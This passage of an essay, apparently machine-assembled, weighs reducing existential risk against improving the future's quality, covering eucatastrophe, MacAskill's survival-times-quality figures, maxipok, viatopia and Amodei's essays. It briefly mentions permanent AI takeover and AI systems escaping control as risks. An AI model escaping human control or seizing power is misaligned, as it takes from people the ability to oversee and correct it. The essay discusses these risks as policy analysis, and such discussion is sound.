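Suppose the future is worth 100 before the takeover, and the regime leaves a 1% chance of recovering all of that value. The takeover cuts the expected value to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe whatever happens later. An escape would raise the value from 1 back to 100, which makes it a eucatastrophe. If the regime made escape impossible, the value would fall from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count that as another existential catastrophe, because it destroys all the remaining expected value.

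J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reserve the term for events of enormous importance, and their main example is the origin of life. The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes new technology, uses it much more broadly. In an online essay, elteerkers and Skoglund report that the institute's website has listed safe fusion power and cryopreservation (preserving bodies or tissue at very low temperatures) as possible eucatastrophes. Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, doubted that even automating all the labour needed for everyone to live comfortably would qualify, because its effect on the long-term future is unclear. *What if the future could actually be good?*, published in Foresight's Existential Hope newsletter, also uses "existential hope" to mean a belief that people can build a flourishing future,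 rather than the chance of one.

The looser usage makes it easy to apply an argument to cases it doesn't fit. If an event would transform the whole future, even a small chance of it might deserve a great deal of money. That argument doesn't fit fusion power, which has to compete with other ways of making electricity on cost and on how soon it would be ready.

Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are often the same activity. Suppose the future is equally likely to be very good, worth 100, or mediocre, worth 10, so its expected value is 55. Securing the good outcome would add 45 and losing it would subtract 45, so making it more likely both reduces risk and increases hope. The overlap disappears if the good outcome is already 98% likely. Losing it would still be a catastrophe, but securing it would add less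 than 2, too little to count as a eucatastrophe. Greaves leaves open whether there are any plausible eucatastrophes that people could do much to bring about.

### What the work looks like

Worldbuilding is a kind of best-case work in which participants invent a future world in enough detail to test whether its parts fit together, then ask how people could get there. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known mainly for its warnings about AI, ran a contest in which entrants had to imagine a hopeful 2045 with human-level AI already in use. It also helped create a free course that covers technology, governance, economics and everyday life, according to Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*. Detailed stories seem likelier than they are, so the exercise is probably more useful when participants also plan for obstacles, as in mental contrasting.

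Other supporters want institutions to represent people who don't exist yet. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, created by a 2015 law. Israel's parliament had one too but closed the office after a single term, so such institutions can be short-lived. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, suggests building foresight into the rules. For instance, treaties on outer space or the rights of digital minds could lapse unless governments renewed them, and governments could ban claims to resources in space for a fixed period.

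elteerkers and Skoglund compare developing neglected green technology with persuading people to burn less fuel. Both reduce the harm from climate change, but the technology could also make energy more plentiful, so they would prefer the technology if both reduced risk equally. They use the same reasoning to suggest that AI safety may deserve more attention than nuclear security, because safe AI could do more good than safely guarded warheads.

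Technologies that favour defence are hard to place in either category. Far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill germs in the air, could slow an engineered pandemic. They might also prevent ordinary flu every winter, so they would be worth having even without such a pandemic. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts them as work on survival.

### Why aim at anything beyond safety?

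Having a target affects choices that people make early and can't easily change. If a government wants only a safe soil bacterium, it will accept any strain that passes the tests. If it also wants the poorest farmers to gain, it needs a strain that works without purchased chemicals and a licence that lets farmers grow their own supply. It has to ask for both before a company has spent years on a different product. Foresight Institute's *2023 Existential Hope Day* goes further and claims that "We cannot create what we cannot imagine". That is too strong, since Alexander Fleming wasn't looking for penicillin when he found it.

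A shared aim might also bring in people who distrust talk of risk. elteerkers and Skoglund think a hopeful approach could appeal to technologists such as Andreessen, who complain that safety advocates ignore the benefits. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* quotes Amodei's argument that people need a goal that would leave everyone better off.

Suppose two countries are racing to build a powerful AI, and the winner will get benefits worth 90 and the loser 10. Each has 80 at stake in finishing first, which is a strong reason to skip safety tests. Agreeing to share the benefits 55 to 45 would weaken that reason, because only 10 would then be at stake. But describing a future of abundance won't slow either country down unless the loser can trust the winner to share, and the message trials gave little reason to think that hope by itself makes people act.

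The remaining argument is that survival doesn't guarantee a good future. This one has had the most careful treatment.

### Two points against seventy-two

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers: the chance that humanity survives this century, and the quality of the future if it does. The best future that people could feasibly reach counts as 100%. MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for survival and 10% for quality, so the future is worth

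0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08,

or 8 points out of 100. The table shows what it would be worth if people completely solved one problem or both.

| Problem solved | Survival | Quality | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8 | – |
| Risk to survival | 100% | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| Poor quality | 80% | 100% | 80 | 72 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100 | 92 |

By this measure, poor quality is a problem 36 times as large as the risk to survival. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole 20% risk. Solving both problems would add 18 points beyond the gains from solving each one alone, because a perfect future is worth more when it is certain to happen.

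*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts anything that fixes the future at almost no value as a failure to survive, so the 20% includes a permanent takeover by AI as well as extinction. MacAskill thinks a future at 10% could still be wonderful by today's standards, though far short of the best. Most of the 72 points are therefore benefits that people would go without and never know it. Someone who gives worse outcomes extra weight, as Buchak allows, would count those points for less.

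The figure for quality depends on how high a ceiling people can imagine. Forethought sets the ceiling at the best one in 10,000 of the futures that a person considers possible. Even if nothing in the world changed, quality would fall from 10% to 1% if someone decided that the best futures were ten times better than they had thought. The problem of poor quality would then grow from 36 to 396 times the size of the survival problem.

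Many people would put the value of the best possible future much lower. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth. If the best future were more than 1,000 times as good as this, anyone maximising expected value should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of the best future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. The paper acknowledges that common sense rejects this trade. If the common-sense utopia is instead worth 90% of the maximum, and survivors would reliably reach it, survival is the larger problem, because eliminating a 20% risk of extinction gains 18 points while perfecting the future gains 8.

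One reply, made in *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same paper, is that people can always make a terrible world worse, so the future could be dreadful even if there is a low limit on how good it can be. This is a reason to work on improving the quality of the future, but mainly by preventing cruelty, which is closer to the usual work on risk than to worldbuilding.

Forethought also argues that the 2 points are an overestimate, because a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with quality at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with quality at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so a rescued future has an average quality of only 1.9%:

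(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 19%) = 1.9%.

Eliminating the risk would then gain 0.38 points instead of 2. The assumption that danger and bad government go together is plausible but not certain. Forethought mentions a possible exception. If AI turns out to need much less computing power than people think, a takeover would be more likely, but the best futures would also be better.

### From the size of a problem to a budget

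A foundation can't decide where to put its next grant from the 72 points alone, because no grant can buy a perfect future. As with containment and crop research for the soil bacterium, the foundation needs to know how much a given sum would achieve. That depends on tractability (how easy it is to make progress on the problem) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it).

Forethought thinks work toward the best outcomes is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work to prevent catastrophe. The gap could also grow, because people who realise they are in danger will pay for protection, while hardly anyone would pay to have distant galaxies used well. Forethought calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, based on the American government's valuation of a life at about $10 million.

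That lack of interest is also an obstacle. A single foundation can buy protective equipment or pay for AI safety research, but most proposals about AI rights or space need laws, and often treaties. The work may also produce results too late. AI safety took many years to become a useful field, and Forethought judged in August 2025 that the case for quality work was stronger if AI with general human-level ability was at least three years away. Still, AI safety looked hopeless a decade ago, and researchers made progress by working on small versions of the problem in existing systems. Work on space law could start the same way, with rules for mining asteroids.

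Forethought guesses that improving the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than reducing existential risk, which roughly cancels the advantage of being more neglected. The group also thinks that poor quality is about 100 times the larger problem, so multiplying the factors together would give work on quality a huge advantage. Yet the group concludes only that the two deserve at least roughly similar priority, and MacAskill isn't confident that quality should come first. This caution makes sense because the tractability figure is a guess. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, by a supporter of the series, is less cautious and ranks quality above existential risk for additional work.

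A small example shows how much depends on that guess. A foundation has $15 million, and other donors already spend $40 million on survival and $5 million on quality. Returns diminish so that each doubling of the total spent on a problem achieves the same amount. Doubling the money for survival lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, which is worth 0.1 points when quality is 10%. The effect of doubling the money for quality is much less certain, so the table shows the gains, in points, for three possibilities.

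| Rise in quality from each doubling | All to survival | $10m to survival, $5m to quality | All to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 percentage points | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.200 |
| 0.025 percentage points | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| 0.010 percentage points | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.016 |

Under the most hopeful assumption, the foundation should spend all its money on quality. Under the middle one, it should split the money between quality and survival, and under the least hopeful, it should spend everything on survival. The sizes of the two problems are the same in all three cases.

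In the middle row, if other donors already spent $20 million on quality instead of $5 million, the foundation's money would add little to quality, and the best of the three choices would be to spend it all on survival. The same is true if quality is already 20% instead of 10%, because each added point of survival is then worth twice as much.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect a mix of risk reduction and work toward the best outcomes across the field, since the first few projects on a neglected problem are usually the best. Individual donors and researchers needn't split their effort. Forethought expects personal fit to often decide which problem someone should work on.

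### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

The main rival to this mixture is Bostrom's maxipok rule, under which altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, maxipok uses probabilities, but it gives no weight to differences among acceptable futures.

The best case for the rule is that survivors can fix their mistakes. A civilisation that lasts for millions of years will have time to discover what is valuable and enough wealth to pursue it. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path on their own. If so, futures fall into two groups, nearly perfect and nearly worthless, and people today can help only by keeping humanity out of the worthless group. Any other improvements they worked on would be wasted effort, because their descendants would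 make them anyway.

*Beyond Existential Risk* answers with an example in which terrorists may soon be able to make weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also make authoritarian rule permanent and all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the government is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it is worth 95. Following Maxipok would still mean accepting it. The paper also doubts that survivors would drift towards the best path, since an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it.

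Cotton-Barratt, who helped to define existential hope, thinks this objection is misdirected. In forum comments collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt argues that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so finding a case where it fails doesn't refute it. Critics would have to show that another rule leads to better decisions. Cotton-Barratt also suspects that most changes with predictable effects over such long periods would keep humanity from achieving over 90% of what it otherwise could. Those changes would count as existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them.

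If that is right, the two sides agree about permanent dictatorship and differ mainly over smaller losses, such as the 5% in the example. The example's arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure 5% of the value of all future civilisation. People can at least roughly estimate whether a policy makes extinction less likely. Maxipok is therefore a reasonable default for someone choosing between projects that leave institutions much as they are. It is a poor guide to a policy that would make people safer by concentrating power, because it leaves out the main harm such a policy would do.

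### When people build utopia

From 1958, China's government tried to reach communist abundance within a few years by moving farmers into huge communes. Admitting to a poor harvest looked disloyal, so officials reported enormous ones, and the state took grain that the villages needed. Tens of millions of people starved. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by elteerkers and Skoglund, warns that people who believe they are finally building paradise have been very willing to "purge" and crush whoever stood in the way.

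MacAskill's calculation could encourage the same attitude. Suppose a movement were sure that it could double the quality of the future, from 10% to 20%. It could then accept a rise in the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 60% without lowering the future's expected value, since 0.4 × 0.2 equals 0.8 × 0.1. Planners who expect their own projects to succeed will overestimate the gain, and they can excuse more harm along the way when the future they imagine is closer to perfect.

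MacAskill agrees that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake, and he rejects pursuing good outcomes by whatever means. He instead proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could reach a very good future without knowing in advance what it looks like. In such a society, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could thrive, and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions.

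Viatopia removes the blueprint that made past utopias so rigid, but not the zeal behind them. Someone still has to decide which decisions are reflective enough, and a movement could silence its opponents in the name of reflection as easily as in the name of communism. A better protection is to keep projects small enough to abandon and to let critics publish the results, which village officials in China could not safely do. People can also use fear to justify coercion, as the world government example shows, so a planner who avoids utopias and looks only at risks needs the same protection.

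### Agreeing on disasters but not on ideals

Almost everyone wants humanity to survive. One sample debate question in Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, is whether any work on the value of the future has equally wide moral support. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that any does, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for choosing them. Work toward the best outcomes could then become a dangerous contest between rival ideals.

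However, much of the work toward the best outcomes doesn't require agreement about the ideal. Communists and libertarians both want a cure for Alzheimer's disease. People with opposed ideals can also agree to stop any one group from using AI to seize power, if each fears that a rival group would do it. *Against Maxipok* predicts that different groups will control different parts of the future's resources, in which case they wouldn't need to agree on one ideal.

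These replies work best for medicine and for limits on power, and less well for proposals that sound neutral but disadvantage someone. A ban on claiming resources in space keeps the question open for later generations, but it also takes an advantage away from whichever country has the best rockets. Agreement about survival is also more limited than it looks, because governments can all oppose extinction and still dispute which of them should slow down.

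### Enthusiasm and unsafe speed

Hopeful visions of AI could bring more money and talent into AI development before anyone knows how to make it safe. elteerkers and Skoglund treat over-excitement as a very important argument against their own proposal. The loss could easily exceed the gain. If a campaign's excitement raised the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 21%, the campaign would have to raise quality from 10% to about 10.13% to make up for it. This increase of 0.13 percentage points is roughly five times what a doubling of spending achieved in the middle row of the foundation's table.

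Saying nothing about benefits also has disadvantages. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on an online forum, argues that focusing on what could go wrong may lead people to neglect good uses of AI. It adds that AI models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI, so gloomy predictions might be partly self-fulfilling. Amodei similarly suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stories of machines rebelling could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour. If so, writers could help by describing AI systems that behave well, without urging anyone to build them faster.

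elteerkers and Skoglund's own answer is to tie enthusiasm to safety, through strategies such as differential technological development. Bostrom proposed this idea in 2002. People should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others.

### Two ways of joining the aims

Differential technological development serves both aims by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a tool that could help terrorists make a virus will be ready in five years, and a defence against the virus in seven. If each year without the defence carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the gap adds a risk of about 2%. Delaying the tool by two years would close the gap, but people would lose two years of the tool's benefits. They would keep those benefits if the gap were closed by speeding up the defence instead.

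For the soil bacterium, the strategy might mean first developing a strain that dies without a nutrient that farmers spread on their fields. The strain could hardly survive on wild land, so the government could allow it on more farms. But farmers would have to buy the nutrient, so making the bacterium safer this way would work against the aim of helping the poorest.

The strategy also requires someone to judge in advance which technologies are protective. This is fairly easy for germ-killing lamps but much harder for an AI model that finds software flaws, because defenders can use it to repair the flaws and attackers can use it to break in.

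Amodei combines the two aims differently, describing the benefits as the goal but working mostly on the risks. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how AI could transform medicine, poor countries, peace and work. Amodei's 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel, covers the dangers on the way, from AI systems that escape control to dictators who use them to seize power. The 2024 essay gives a reason for concentrating on risk, which is that market forces will probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend heavily on what people do. Amodei describes the risks as the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future.

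MacAskill would dispute that last claim, since on the figures in *Introducing Better Futures* humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still miss nine-tenths of the possible value. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because Amodei's list of dangers includes mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of wealth, which could make civilisation much worse without ending it.

The argument from leverage is sound but limited. Companies don't need charity to build AI that writes software, because customers pay for it. But markets neglect people who haven't been born and people who can't pay, such as children who don't get enough vitamin A. So the argument supports leaving profitable benefits to companies and spending public or charitable money on both safety and unprofitable benefits.

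The two approaches also lead to different policies. Amodei wants governments to intervene as surgically as possible, with limited rules now and stronger ones if evidence of danger appears. This suits a planner who can't tell which technologies will prove dangerous. Differential technological development requires planners to make that judgment sooner, and someone who follows it might develop the most general AI systems last, after defences and narrower medical tools. Amodei's company builds general systems now. He regards the basic development of AI as inevitable, and if it is, one company's restraint would achieve little. But the company earns its money from that development, so outsiders should ask for independent evidence before accepting that nobody could choose a different order.

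### Who gains from talk of benefits?

Amodei acknowledges the conflict of interest. In his 2024 essay, he writes that one reason he has said little about AI's benefits is that AI companies can sound like propagandists, or as if they were trying to distract people from the harms. A company that persuades officials its products will soon cure cancer may get lighter rules, cheaper electricity and more investment, even if they don't.

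Warnings can be good for business as well. Quartz reads Amodei's essay on risk partly as a positioning statement. A company that calls its technology extraordinarily dangerous is also telling customers how powerful it is, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than a company with a large legal department.

Some of the funding for best-case work comes from nonprofits rather than companies that sell AI. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) records a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the Existential Hope programme. Such funding makes it easier to publish visions of the future in which the largest AI companies play no part, though nonprofits also have an interest in pleasing donors and defending their programmes.

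Officials can test a company's claims about benefits by asking what share of its computing power goes to medical research, who will be able to afford the results, and whether the cures need its most capable models or could come from narrower ones.
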